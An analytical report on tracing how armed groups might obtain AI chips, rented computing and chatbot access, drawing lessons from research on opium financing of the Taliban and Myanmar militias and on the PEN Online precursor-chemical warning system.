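# Tracing AI chips, cloud computing and model access to armed groups: what the opium trade teaches

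## The question, the goods and what is known so far

Armed groups, meaning organised forces that fight and are not part of a state's regular army, have lived partly off opium in Afghanistan and Myanmar for decades. Police forces, UN agencies and academics have worked out ways of tracing how the drug becomes money and who handles it along the way. AI now raises its own tracing problem. An investigator at a customs service, a chip maker or an AI company might suspect that an armed group is getting AI capability through other people. A trading company may be buying servers for the group, a reseller may be renting it computing by the hour, or a sympathiser abroad may be paying for its chatbot accounts. The investigator might have a company name, a few invoices and perhaps an address. Would the opium investigators' methods help, and where would they mislead?

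Opium becomes money for fighters through a fairly simple chain. Farmers cut the poppy pods, collect the gum and sell it to local traders, often against an advance taken months earlier. The traders sell to refiners, who use industrial chemicals to make morphine and then heroin, and smugglers carry the product across one or more borders to wholesalers. Payment comes back partly in cash and partly through hawala, a system in which money dealers pay out on each other's word and settle their debts later. An armed group can make money from this chain without running any of it, by taxing the harvest, charging refiners for protection and collecting tolls on the roads, though some commanders also trade for their own profit.

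With AI, the group would be at the other end of the chain, as the customer. That difference is reason enough to be careful with the comparison, and nobody appears to have compared the two trades at length before. The comparison here is an original argument that draws on separate research on drug money and on the diversion and misuse of AI.

In this report, diversion means the transfer of a good or service from a permitted buyer or use to a forbidden one, as when a data-centre company buys servers lawfully and then ships them to someone the seller was not allowed to supply. An intermediary is anyone who handles the goods, money or accounts between the lawful supplier and the final user. This includes a freight forwarder who doesn't know what is in the crates and a cousin abroad who lends out his chatbot login. A proxy is an armed group that a state supports or tolerates because the group serves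 the state's ends. Proxies make tracing harder because a state that already owns AI chips could give its proxy a server, or could do the computing itself and hand over the results without any chip changing hands.

### Chips, rented computing, model access and weights

AI chips are processors that do many calculations in parallel. Most of those in the known smuggling cases come from the American company Nvidia, whose H100 is a common standard of comparison. Sellers usually deliver the chips in servers that hold eight. A group that owned such a server could run AI models without a supplier monitoring it, or adapt an existing model to its own language and documents.

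How much hardware that takes depends mostly on how much memory the model needs. A model consists of parameters, which are numbers set during training. In the compressed form that many people use, each parameter takes up about half a byte. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop. One with 70 billion needs 35 gigabytes, and one with a trillion needs 500. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them could hold the trillion-parameter model and still have some memory left to run it. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes an alleged order of 750 servers for $170 million, or about $227,000 each, a price that an armed group with a steady income could afford.

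Meta used more than 16,000 H100s to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and an armed group has no obvious reason to train a leading model from scratch. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from a Washington think tank, argues more generally that terrorist organisations work under scarcity and pressure, that failed experiments expose them, and that guns and bombs already serve their purposes. They will probably rely on commercial models, open tools and widely available platforms. If that is right, an investigator should expect armed groups to seek single servers at most.

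Cloud providers rent out the same computing power by the hour and keep the chips in their data centres. This suits a customer who needs a lot of computing for a short time, for example to adapt a model or process a large store of video. One eight-chip server could do much of this work in a few days. At a rough recent price of a few dollars per chip per hour, it would cost several hundred dollars a day. The provider knows what it rented out and which account paid, but someone other than the named account holder may be behind the account.

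Model access is the use of an AI model through an account or programming interface that its provider runs. The user needs only a phone, a connection and a login to get help with translation, drafting, computer code, advice and planning from models far better than most that fit on a laptop. The sums involved are tiny. The German broadcaster DW reports that Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, watched extremists' channels on the messaging app Telegram and saw supporters splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

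The last good is a model's weights, its trained parameters. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, and anyone can download and run the model. By CSIS's count, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted 368,944 text-generating models on 26 May 2026. Most are presumably small or variants of one another, but a group needs only one good model, which it can download once and copy any number of times. Adam Hadley of the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, quoted in Small Wars Journal, points out that a government worried about a closed model can turn to the one operator that runs it, which can audit, restrict or withdraw the model. No single operator has that control over a model whose weights have been published.

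Downloading open weights does not count as diversion in the sense above either, since the developer has already permitted everyone to do it. Open weights matter to a tracer because they change what a group needs to obtain. A group that has them no longer needs an account with a model provider, but to run one of the larger models it needs chips or rented computing, which leave a trail.

### What the law forbids

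Two sets of American rules apply. One restricts advanced chips because of what China might do with them, and the other restricts nearly everything for a list of named people and organisations.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the chip rules in October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added high-performance chips, and the computers and assemblies that contain them, to the US control list. A seller needs a licence to export these items to China, re-export them there from a third country or transfer them within China, and officials were to presume that most applications should be refused. The stated reasons were China's military modernisation, weapons programmes and surveillance of citizens; they did not include armed groups. The same chips also need a licence on anti-terrorism grounds when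 they go to Iran, Syria or North Korea, but this requirement is again set by country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has since changed the rules several times. From November 2023, the licence requirement depended on where the buyer was headquartered as well as where the chips were going. The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated in May 2026 that a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of the listed countries needs a licence wherever the company itself is. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy for some chips. According to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, sellers of hardware such as Nvidia's H200 can now get case-by-case review for China and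 Macau if they meet conditions that include checks on the customer and on remote use.

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security published an interim rule on remote access to what it calls "super intelligence" chips. The rule is meant to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get computing that they could not lawfully import. This is a large change for anyone tracing rented computing, because the older rules dealt mainly with where a chip went and much less with who was logged in to it.

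The second set of rules does cover armed groups that the United States has listed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.8 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* requires a licence for any item subject to US export rules when the purchaser, end user or a consignee in between is on the Treasury's sanctions list under certain headings. Two of these headings cover terrorism, and four cover drug trafficking and other criminal networks. Officials review applications with a presumption of denial, and the usual exceptions do not apply. An armed group listed for selling heroin, and never for terrorism, therefore falls under the same ban as a designated terrorist organisation, and the ban covers an ordinary laptop as well as an H100. When officials introduced the present version in the Bureau's *Commerce Rule Advances U.S. National Security by Enhancing Coordination*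 (2024), they stressed that it also covers deals in American goods in which no American takes part.

Export rules mainly cover items, but a criminal statute in the U.S. Code, *Providing material support or resources to designated foreign terrorist organizations*, also covers services. Anyone who knowingly gives such an organisation material support faces up to 20 years in prison, or life if someone dies as a result. The statute defines support to include services and intangible property as well as goods, so on its wording a chatbot subscription or a rented server should qualify. The most important condition for tracing is that the supplier must know of the group's designation or its terrorist activity. An honest supplier who sells through a chain of intermediaries may know neither.

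An armed group on none of these lists can be just as dangerous, and selling to it may be legal unless another rule forbids it. Even for listed groups, the law is largely untested on AI models. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) notes that the United States and EU member states both permit export controls on technology that could strengthen terrorists, but that no government is publicly known to have used them for this purpose on an AI model. The US government has shown that it can control the export of models, as it temporarily did in June 2026 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

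### Which kinds of diversion have come to light

The best-documented diversion of AI chips is to China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts five federal prosecutions, several involving transit through Southeast Asia. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reports on the buyers. Many of the allegations have not yet gone to trial.

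Russia also gets American chips despite the controls, but they are mostly of a different kind. Gerut describes cheap microcontrollers and similar parts, the sort used in cars and washing machines. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency found 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons and traced 72% to the United States. These figures are good evidence that ordinary electronics get past export controls, but an investigator can learn little from them about AI servers, which are expensive, comparatively few and much harder to mistake for something else.

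No court case, press investigation or research paper public as of early December 2026 appears to describe controlled AI chips reaching a non-state armed group. Investigators may not have looked. David Rybicki, a lawyer who specialises in such cases, told Gerut that the top enforcement priority is "anything with a China nexus", and most investigations take years to surface. A single server would also be easy to miss compared with the consignments in known cases, which allegedly included 400 chips in one case and $2.5 billion worth of servers in another. It is also possible that there is nothing to find, because groups can get what they want from a phone. This second explanation seems more likely for now, because most of the plausible uses require little hardware, but the record is too thin to rule out the first. There is also no public evidence of an armed group renting advanced chips through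 a cloud provider.

Most of the available evidence concerns model access. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, and found that its factions use leading AI systems at every stage of military activity, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Other reports also describe militants using AI, but on weaker evidence. Researchers believe that JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Mali, has used AI in modifying drones, according to DW. Indian investigators reportedly wrote in a charge sheet that the main accused in the Delhi bombing of November 2025, whom they linked to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, had consulted ChatGPT. Hadley, in the issue summarised by WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026), counts more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant,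 involving at least 11 different tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. That total probably includes people who acted alone, and the use of AI in a plot does not mean that the plot depended on it.

Most of this evidence shows that someone in or near an armed group used a model, but not how they got access. Outside Juelich's interviews, the reports seldom cover who opened the account, who paid for it or whether an intermediary was involved. A fighter who signs up under his own name breaks the provider's terms, but there is no chain of intermediaries to trace.

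Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, reviewing the field in CTC Sentinel (2026), finds that studies of current misuse rely mainly on open sources and the monitoring of online platforms, and deal largely with propaganda. Researchers who work this way see what a group publishes but would miss a quartermaster who asks a chatbot to plan fuel deliveries. Heath reports that terrorism scholars disagree about whether adoption is still ad hoc and the danger overstated, or whether AI already multiplies what these groups can do. Neither side has much data on quantities, whereas investigators of the opium trade can at least measure fields and collect prices.

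## Mapping how opium money reaches armed groups in Afghanistan and Myanmar

Satellite images of fields and lists of market prices give investigators some idea of how much opium there is, but to learn who makes money from it, they have to ask the people who pay. Mansfield's *Nimroz and Samangan* (2024) describes how he and the mapping company Alcis do this in Afghanistan. For each payment, they record the amount, the recipient and the unit he charges for, which may be a kilogram, a truck or a plot of land. They don't try to separate taxes from bribes and gifts, because Afghans may use any of these words for money that goes to people with power. They ask each person only about the part of the journey he knows at first hand, because a trader often doesn't know what his driver pays at checkpoints, and the driver may not know what the cargo sells for. They then check the interviews against satellite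 imagery, which can show a new checkpoint, a storage yard or a queue of trucks.

### Farmers, traders and refiners

A poppy farmer pays a levy to a collector and often owes part of the crop to the trader who gave him an advance. The farmgate price, the price he receives for the crop, is therefore a poor guide to what he keeps. *Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise* (Bjelica, 2026) reports that farmers still describe debt, failed crops and a lack of alternatives.

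Afghans usually call the levy ushr, which means one-tenth and in Islamic law is a tithe on the harvest. Village mullahs traditionally received it in return for religious services. In the 1990s the Taliban began sending the tithe on opium to their own treasury, according to *PIPE DREAMS* (Felbab-Brown, 2021). During the later insurgency they collected ushr on legal crops as well as opium, according to *Taliban Taxation in Afghanistan* (2022), which draws on fieldwork in Helmand, Ghazni and Kunduz.

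Mansfield (2021), in *A Taxing Narrative*, found that the Taliban got far less than the tenth of the opium that many outsiders had assumed from the tax's name. He draws on more than 6,000 household interviews in six provinces between 2012 and 2020. In the southwest, where most of the poppy grew, farmers typically owed a fixed 225 grams of opium per jerib (a fifth of a hectare), or about 2.5% of the yield. In Nangarhar, Badakhshan and Balkh, they usually paid cash after the harvest, often little more than $20. Farmers everywhere understated their land and yields or handed over their worst opium. Most made sure to pay something, because paying nothing might make them look like opponents of the Taliban.

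An investigator should therefore be careful about treating a payment as a sign of support. *Conflict, taxation, and development* (D'Souza and Mampilly, 2024) distinguishes donors, extortion victims and taxpayers. Donors give without any threat of violence. Extortion victims pay because they fear what will happen otherwise. Taxpayers pay on a regular schedule under publicly announced rules, out of some mixture of consent and fear. Ushr often came close to a tax by this definition. For *How Opium Profits the Taliban*, Peters (2009) surveyed about 300 people in and around the trade in southern Afghanistan and the Pakistani borderlands. She found that in areas the Taliban dominated, the village commander gave farmers written receipts for their opium. Her researchers also heard of farmers who complained to the leadership about overcharging, and of leaders who punished the commander.

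The opium goes from the village trader to wholesalers, who worked for years from bazaars in towns such as Sangin and Musa Qala. Much of this business needed no cash. Shopkeepers in the south took lumps of opium for groceries and petrol, and Taliban commanders could deposit opium in warehouses and draw on it later. When NATO troops retook Musa Qala in December 2007, they found 11 tons of opium stored there. Anyone looking only for money transfers would have missed these payments. The traders' loans may be easier to find. Mansfield notes that after the Taliban banned poppy in 2000, some merchants with hardly any opium to sell still came to the bazaar to wait for farmers to repay them.

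Refiners may stop at morphine base or heroin base, or produce finished heroin. A refinery needs a site, fuel and workers, so it is harder to hide than a sack of opium. Some refineries in Musa Qala reportedly employed as many as sixty men. A few Taliban commanders ran refineries themselves.

Sources disagree widely about how much the Taliban charged other refiners. Peters reported a levy of up to $250 per kilogram refined. Mansfield found that in early 2021 refiners in Nimroz and neighbouring Bakwa paid $1.88 per kilogram, and that carriers paid up to another $3.75 to move it. Their figures cover different years and partly different places, which may explain some of the difference. But Mansfield also asks whether refiners could have afforded the alleged levy, a test investigators can use elsewhere. Using costings from around 2020, he puts the net profit on a kilogram of heroin base at about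 $45. A kilogram sold for at least $1,500, so a 10% levy would have cost the refiner at least $150 and put him out of business. On those figures a $250 levy looks impossible, though margins may have been higher when Peters did her research.

### Smugglers, roads and borders

Smuggling networks tend to be families or tribes that span a border. One of the best known belonged to Haji Juma Khan, a trafficker from Nimroz whom American authorities arrested in October 2008. According to Peters, he worked with Taliban leaders and with corrupt officials in Afghanistan, Pakistan and Iran. Nearly all his associates were Brahui, an ethnic group that lives in all three countries. She concludes that he and others like him worked for profit, whatever their customers believed.

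Smugglers paid the Taliban for protection as well as passage. About two-thirds of the people in Peters's survey said that the Taliban's main role in the trade was guarding crops and shipments, and some interviewees described fees of up to a fifth of the consignment. The Taliban did provide this protection. A former commander of an Afghan anti-drug unit told her researcher that when the unit raided a laboratory in southern Helmand, the owner rang the local Taliban commander, whose men arrived within twenty minutes. The unit had to call in American air support to get out.

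Some traffickers paid in goods and services. Azizi and Gundur, in *The Taliban's Drug Trade Revenue and Taxation System*, list such in-kind support alongside religious taxes, conventional taxes and protection payments. Peters heard of traffickers who agreed to supply a set number of pickup trucks each year, and of one who ran a clinic for wounded fighters in the Pakistani city of Quetta. These payments may be the easiest to trace, because a pickup, unlike a kilogram of opium, has a chassis number, an importer and probably a customs declaration.

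The Taliban also charged ordinary traffic on the main highways. XCEPT, a research programme funded by the British government, published a summary of Mansfield's work on roadblocks in August 2026. According to the summary, the Taliban first set up checkpoints on these roads in the years after NATO's combat mission ended in 2014, and had a permanent presence at five points from February 2020. Collectors charged fixed fees and issued receipts so that drivers would not have to pay again at the next Taliban checkpoint. Most of the money came from legal goods, with fees of about $560 for a fuel tanker and $1,625 for a truckload of cigarettes. Smugglers' desert routes had fewer roadblocks and lower charges. An investigator who followed only the opium would therefore have missed much of what the Taliban earned on the roads.

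Such payments are hard to add up because the unit keeps changing. Mansfield gives the example of smuggled fuel. Tractors brought it over the Iranian border in 20-litre containers, and police charged per container. Pickups then took it to the provincial capital, Ziranj, and police charged per vehicle. Tankers carried it on to Kabul past as many as 40 checkpoints, with payment per tanker. Opium is similar, with one charge on the land and others on each kilogram refined or carried.

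Officials at the border let shipments through for a cut. Felbab-Brown names Kabul airport and the crossings at Spin Boldak and Ziranj among the places where this happened. Buyers in Iran and Pakistan then take over, and other dealers move the drugs on towards Europe and elsewhere. Iran and Pakistan are transit countries, but they also have many users of their own. Peters found little sign that Taliban officials took part in the trade after the opium left the region. Police who start from a heroin seizure in Europe therefore have to trace the drugs back through several owners to reach the last person who paid the Taliban.

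### The officials who took a share

The Taliban's opponents made money from the same chain, and in some places they made more. Mansfield estimates that officials of the Afghan Republic collected about $7.6 million a year in drug bribes in two districts of Nimroz on the Iranian border. The Taliban made about $5.1 million from drugs in Bakwa and the north of the province. The 200-kilometre highway between Ziranj and Delarem had as many as 18 checkpoints, most of them belonging to the national police. Government and Taliban posts were often close together, and each side avoided fighting that would have stopped the traffic altogether.

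People got the profitable posts through personal connections. The head of the Nimroz provincial council had one brother in command of the border police and another in parliament. Kabul could appoint an outsider, but he got little done without the agreement of families like this one. A list of who appointed whom to a border post can be as useful to an investigator as a list of payments.

Foreign governments helped put some of these men in power. After the invasion of 2001, the United States relied on warlords for intelligence and for fighting the Taliban and al-Qaeda, and many of them had been in the drug trade since the 1980s. When a campaign against traffickers began in 2004, local strongmen used it against their rivals. Its teams mostly targeted small traders who could not bribe or intimidate them, according to Felbab-Brown. Larger operators took over more of the trade, and the Taliban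 found new customers among traffickers who needed protection from the raids. Arrest and seizure records from those years therefore partly reflect which traffickers lacked protection.

Officials also supplied much of the information about the Taliban's finances. Mansfield found that members of the Republic's government often made bold claims about what the Taliban earned from drugs and played down what their own side took. An investigator who traced the money using only government intelligence would have missed the government's own share.

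### What changed when the Taliban took power

Until August 2021 the levies financed an insurgency. As Peters describes, the village commander spent much of the ushr on wages, food, fuel and weapons, and passed a share up through the district and province to a central finance committee. The shares varied from place to place, and some commanders fought each other over them.

Since then the Taliban have been the government, and many of the same people have continued to collect taxes. In Nimroz, the man who had overseen the insurgents' provincial economic commission became head of the official one. The new authorities raised the tax on opium from $1 a kilogram in March 2021 to $6.66, and by November 2022 traders paid all of it at the border. In February 2023, ten months after the Taliban had outlawed poppy, their Supreme Court banned taxes on opium, and Mansfield found that collection had stopped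 by March. The trade continued. *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (Global Issues, 2026) cites a UN survey that estimates this year's opium crop at just under 1,500 tonnes.

A trader in Bakwa who paid a Taliban collector in July 2021 was financing an armed group, but by September the same payment was a tax to Afghanistan's rulers, whether or not other countries recognised them. Some of the later money may still have gone to commanders with their own ambitions, because XCEPT lists the drugs economy among the places where they now seek a share of the spoils. An armed group in a poppy district does not necessarily fund itself from opium. Felbab-Brown notes that the Afghan branch of Islamic State was deeply involved in the trade around Herat but tried to eradicate poppy in Nangarhar.

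### How states have used opium to finance proxies

Many of these groups also had a state behind them. A state could pay a proxy directly in money or weapons, which leaves budgets and delivery records, even if they stay secret for decades. It could give the proxy a licence to trade, so that the group supported itself under official protection. Evidence of a licence includes which traders pass checkpoints without a search. Or a foreign patron could tolerate the proxy's trafficking by declining to investigate it or arrest anyone. Tolerance leaves little evidence except reports that nobody followed up, and it can be hard to tell from incompetence.

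The Afghan resistance to the Soviet occupation in the 1980s received both direct payment and tolerance. The United States and Saudi Arabia gave the fighters, the mujahideen, hundreds of millions of dollars a year through Pakistan's military intelligence agency, the ISI, which chose the recipients. Nasim Akhundzada, a powerful commander in Helmand, got comparatively little of it. Peters describes how Akhundzada set production quotas for poppy farmers, lent them money and kept an office in an Iranian border town to manage his shipments. Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, one of the ISI's favourites, also invested in heroin laboratories along the border, so lack of aid cannot be the whole explanation for commanders' involvement in the drug trade.

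American officials knew about at least some of this. The Washington Post reported in 1990 that US diplomats had received first-hand accounts of heroin trafficking by Afghan guerrillas and Pakistani officers and had declined to investigate. Edmund McWilliams, an American envoy to the resistance in 1988 and 1989, later told Peters that defeating the Soviets was the only objective and that bringing up the drug trade "was on no one's agenda". This is unusually good evidence that Washington tolerated the trade, because an official who was there admits it, but it does not show that Washington organised or wanted the trade.

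The role of Pakistan's army is less certain. In 1985 a Pakistani magazine quoted eyewitnesses who said that sealed army trucks were carrying heroin. The next year police arrested two officers separately, each with 220 kilograms of the drug. Military squads took both men out of police custody, and both soon "escaped". A 1987 CIA analysis described widespread corruption and blamed low military pay. The public evidence does not settle whether this was an organised operation or the work of corrupt officers whose friends protected them.

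Researchers also disagree about whether drug money helped create the Taliban. Peters argues that smugglers, traders and trucking businesses backed the movement from its start in 1994. Felbab-Brown traces its early resources to Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the smuggling of legal goods, and thinks it took up opium later to win political support in the countryside. The accounts overlap, since both include trucking interests and outside sponsors. Peters's main example of an early backer is the trader Haji Bashar Noorzai, but she concedes that it is unclear whether he was a major drug dealer at the time. Felbab-Brown's order of events therefore seems somewhat more likely.

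### Burma's armed traders

Burma, which its military rulers renamed Myanmar in 1989, had a similar history. After the Communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949, several thousand Nationalist soldiers retreated from Yunnan province into Shan State, the hill country where most Burmese opium grows. From 1951 the CIA sent them weapons through Thailand, hoping they would tie down Communist forces. Their attempts to invade Yunnan failed. Under pressure from Burma and the United Nations, Taiwan evacuated many of the troops in 1953 and 1954, and more in 1961.

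Those who stayed lived largely off opium. They taxed farmers, escorted mule caravans to the Thai border and sold to buyers with connections in the Thai police. Thailand later allowed two of the Nationalist forces to settle on its side of the border as a buffer against communist insurgents. Thailand's tolerance kept the troops in business after most of the direct payments that had got them established stopped.

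Historians dispute how much of this the United States was responsible for. Alfred McCoy, in *The Politics of Heroin in Southeast Asia* (1972), argued that the CIA was complicit because it armed and protected allies who lived off the opium trade. The agency denied taking part in trafficking. There is little doubt about the arms deliveries, but it is much harder to establish how much officials in Washington knew about the opium, and when. The effect of American support on opium production is also hard to judge, because people in these hills had been growing poppy long before the Nationalists arrived.

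General Ne Win's regime in Burma was short of money and fighting several ethnic and communist rebellions at once. In 1963 it began allowing local strongmen to form home-guard militias, the Ka Kwe Ye. The militias were to fight the rebels in return for the use of government roads and towns for business, which in practice included opium. The government paid almost nothing for these fighters, but it had little control over them once they were rich.

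Khun Sa led one of these militias. In 1967 he defied the Nationalists who dominated the trade by sending a caravan with about 16 tons of opium into Laos, and they attacked it. General Ouane Rattikone of the Laotian army, by most accounts the intended buyer, then bombed both sides and took the opium for himself. The Burmese authorities arrested Khun Sa in 1969 and disbanded the militias in 1973. He left prison in 1974, after his men had kidnapped two Soviet doctors, and rebuilt his army from a base in northern Thailand.

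Thai troops drove Khun Sa back into Burma in 1982. By then he presented himself as a leader of the Shan struggle for independence, but American prosecutors, who later indicted him, regarded him as a heroin trafficker. People who knew him disagreed about how much the cause meant to him. He surrendered to the Burmese army in January 1996 and lived in Rangoon until his death in 2007. He was never tried in the United States. The Burmese state had licensed, imprisoned, fought and sheltered him at different times, so a map that named his protector without giving a date would have been wrong for most of his career.

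The United Wa State Army is harder to classify. It grew out of a 1989 mutiny within the Communist Party of Burma, which China had armed in earlier decades. The military government quickly agreed to a ceasefire that let the Wa leaders keep their weapons and their territory on the Chinese border, and trade largely freely. In the 1990s the Wa fought Khun Sa's forces, which suited the government. The US Treasury sanctioned the group as a drug trafficking organisation in 2003, and American prosecutors charged several of its leaders in 2005, the same year the group declared its territory free of opium.

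The ceasefire worked much like a licence, but the Wa have never been under the Burmese army's command and have refused to join its border force. China is now their most important outside connection. Analysts disagree about whether China directs them or mainly wants a quiet border, so the public evidence does not support calling them a Chinese proxy.

The idea of a licence fits smaller militias better. The army kept using them after the Ka Kwe Ye ended, and from 2009 it reorganised many as border guards or people's militias. They hold territory for the army and run businesses, and police and researchers have repeatedly linked some of them to drugs. An investigator would want to know which militias' vehicles the army lets through, and whether it stops doing so when a militia no longer fights on the army's side.

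Today's chain in Shan State has fewer early steps than the Afghan one. In *Myanmar*, the journalist Peter (2025) reports that traffickers come to the farmers to buy opium, while the civil war that followed the 2021 coup keeps other crops from reaching the market. In some areas buyers pay up to $500 for a kilogram of raw opium, at least twice the price before the coup. Criminal cartels, most of which moved in from China, operate under warlords' protection in enclaves where the government has little power. Khun Oo of the Pa-O Youth Organization, a local charity, says the armed groups want money for guns and recruits.

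### How the routes hide where the drugs came from

Drugs from Shan State pass through several countries, with a new carrier and often new paperwork at each border. Much of the heroin and methamphetamine crosses into Laos or Thailand and then spreads through Southeast Asia, with some going on to Japan and Australia. Thai officials told Peter that traffickers exploit Thailand's good roads, ports and airports. A customs officer in Sydney who opens a parcel from Bangkok may find nothing in the documents to show that the drugs came from beyond Thailand. Myanmar heroin seized in small amounts in Nigeria and parts of Europe had also come through Thailand.

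China is probably still the main market for Myanmar's heroin, so drugs that enter China may go no further. The organisers may also be Chinese, and a shipment can pass from a Chinese-run cartel to Chinese buyers while the part of the operation in Myanmar stays hidden. A recent string of police seizures in northeastern India, which shares a long border with Myanmar, suggests that traffickers are also opening a route to the west.

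Chemists can often tell Southeast Asian heroin from Afghan heroin by its impurities and traces of the production process. This identifies the region the heroin came from, but not the militia that guarded the refinery or the officer who let the truck through. To identify them, investigators need witnesses, payment records or a seizure close to the source.

### The map to draw

A useful map has a row for each link and a column for each type of information that might lead to the next link. The same columns can be used for goods other than opium. In the table below, the levies and receipts come mainly from fieldwork in Afghanistan before August 2021. The loan books, phone records and lists of appointments are suggestions about where evidence ought to be.

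| Link | Who handles the opium | Who takes payment, and for what | Records to look for | Possible protectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | Farmer and harvest workers | Collector or mullah, in opium or cash, usually by area of land | Satellite images, levy receipts, debts to traders | Local commander, officials who spare the field from eradication |
| Village trade | Local trader, or a trafficker who comes to the farm | Whoever controls the area, by the kilogram | Loan books, farmgate prices | Commander, village elders |
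| Wholesale trade | Bazaar merchant, warehouse keeper | Armed group or police, by the kilogram | Stocks, loan books, bazaar prices | Police chief, provincial strongman |
| Refinery | Refiner and workers | Armed group or militia, by the kilogram produced | The site, chemical purchases, wages | Armed group, army-backed militia |
| Smuggling route | Drivers, guards, trafficking family | Checkpoints, by weight or vehicle; sometimes pickups or medical care | Receipts, vehicle imports, phone records | Police, militia commander, warlord |
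| Border crossing | Smuggler, border official | Official or armed group, by bribe or fixed fee | Customs papers, truck counts, lists of appointments | The official's patron, a neighbouring state |
| Foreign buyer | Wholesaler in a transit or consumer country | Usually nobody from the armed group | Seizures, court files, shipping documents | Corrupt officials abroad |

Every entry also needs a date, a source and a note of whether the source saw the payment, heard about it or inferred it. For example, an entry based on Mansfield's fieldwork would record that a refiner in Bakwa paid a Taliban collector $1.88 per kilogram of heroin base in early 2021, according to people in the business. The entry would have to leave the number of kilograms blank or give a rough guess, because Mansfield says that even after two decades of research, the quantities of drugs made and moved in a particular district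 remain the weakest part of his estimates.

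## Deciding what carries over from opium to chips, cloud computing and model access

An armed group sells or taxes opium to get money, but it would have to spend money to get AI. Opium therefore leaves the group's territory, while a server or chatbot subscription would go to the group from a supplier. Payments in kind were an exception in the opium trade, because they brought goods such as the traffickers' pickup trucks to the group.

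This affects who can help an investigator. An Afghan trader who paid at a Taliban checkpoint knew whom he was paying, and many others had paid at the same place, so Mansfield could compare their accounts. A shop that sells a server to a trading company may not know that the company is buying for an armed group. If the group wants only one server, perhaps two or three people know who it is for, and all have good reason to keep quiet. Interviewing many people, the most productive method in Afghanistan, will probably do little to trace chips. It may work better for model access, which more people in a group would use, as Juelich's interviews with former Boko Haram members suggest.

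Crop surveys and farmgate prices are even less help, because they measure what a group could earn. Income limits what a group can buy, but it doesn't show whether the group has bought a server.

### The chemical that heroin refiners have to buy

In one part of the drug trade, goods do move as they do in AI, from lawful suppliers to illicit users. To turn morphine into heroin, refiners need acetic anhydride, a precursor chemical (a lawful industrial chemical that drug makers also need). They usually get it from the lawful chemical industry. According to *EU Drug Market*, which the European Union's drugs agency (EUDA) produced with Europol, manufacturers also use it for plastics, dyes and medicines. Established firms make it, and traffickers often buy it through a front company, whose stated business hides the real buyer or purpose.

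Heroin refiners need very little acetic anhydride compared with the lawful trade. Ninety-one countries imported almost 1.1 billion litres of it in the year to November 2022. Turning the whole Afghan opium harvest of 2022 into heroin would have taken between 240,000 and 725,000 litres, or roughly 0.02% to 0.07% of those imports. An armed group that wanted one AI server would need an even smaller share of the chip trade. Nvidia sells millions of data-centre chips a year, and the eight chips in a server would be 0.0008% of just one million. In both trades, an investigator who looks only at total sales will see nothing unusual.

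Acetic anhydride may even travel along the heroin routes in reverse. In its report for 2017, the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), the independent body that monitors the UN drug treaties, listed eight countries that were transit points for heroin and had also come up in precursor investigations. Dutch police information cited by EUDA suggests that traffickers have sometimes swapped European acetic anhydride for heroin in countries such as Türkiye. An investigator who already knows a group's smuggling partners might therefore check whether those partners have started importing electronics, though this is only an inference from the chemical trade.

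The comparison is imperfect because the chemical goes to a refiner, who often isn't a member of the armed group, whereas the armed group itself would use the server. Proving that a company supplied a heroin laboratory therefore doesn't prove that it supplied the Taliban.

### How a government can object before a shipment leaves

INCB has run an online warning system for precursor chemicals since 2006. It is called Pre-Export Notification Online, or PEN Online, and its legal basis is the UN drug trafficking convention of 1988. A shipment goes through these steps:

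1. The importing country's government formally asks other governments to warn it about shipments of particular chemicals. By November 2024, 122 governments had done so, according to INCB's *Precursors* (2025).
2. The exporter tells its own authorities what it plans to ship. Australia's Office of Drug Control, for example, requires a licence and at least five business days' notice for acetic anhydride, however small the quantity.
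3. The exporting country's authorities send a notice through PEN Online. It contains the names and addresses of the exporter and importer, the chemical, the quantity, the expected date of dispatch and the point of entry.
4. Officials in the importing country check whether the buyer exists, has permission to import the chemical and plausibly needs that much of it.
5. If they are not satisfied, they object or ask for a delay, and the exporting authorities can hold the shipment while both sides investigate.

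In Australia, the exporter can ship after the five days unless officials tell it not to. An importing government that ignores the notices it receives may therefore let a shipment through without making a decision.

In 2025, governments used the system to monitor more than 34,000 planned shipments, according to UN News (2026). They have also stopped suspicious ones. In December 2016, Afghan officials objected to a delivery of 117 tons of acetic anhydride from China. Afghanistan did not allow any imports of the chemical, and nobody could locate the company due to receive it. INCB adds that investigators already suspected the Chinese exporter of supplying acetic anhydride seized in Pakistan. In March 2025, authorities used PEN Online to stop 3 tons of a chemical used to make fentanyl. The chemical had been under international control for only three months, according to the UN Information Service's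 *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026).

The number of objections is a poor measure of how many traffickers the system catches. In the year to November 2024, importing countries objected to 101 of 2,239 planned shipments of acetic anhydride, mostly for administrative reasons. Across all chemicals, INCB found that authorities later released most of the shipments that importing countries had objected to.

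### Where the warnings fail

Some notices go unread. By 2025, governments had sent about 500,000 notices since the system began, and INCB calculated that recipients had viewed 85% of them, leaving about 75,000 unviewed. The problem has been worst in Africa, where some authorities registered but did not check their notices regularly.

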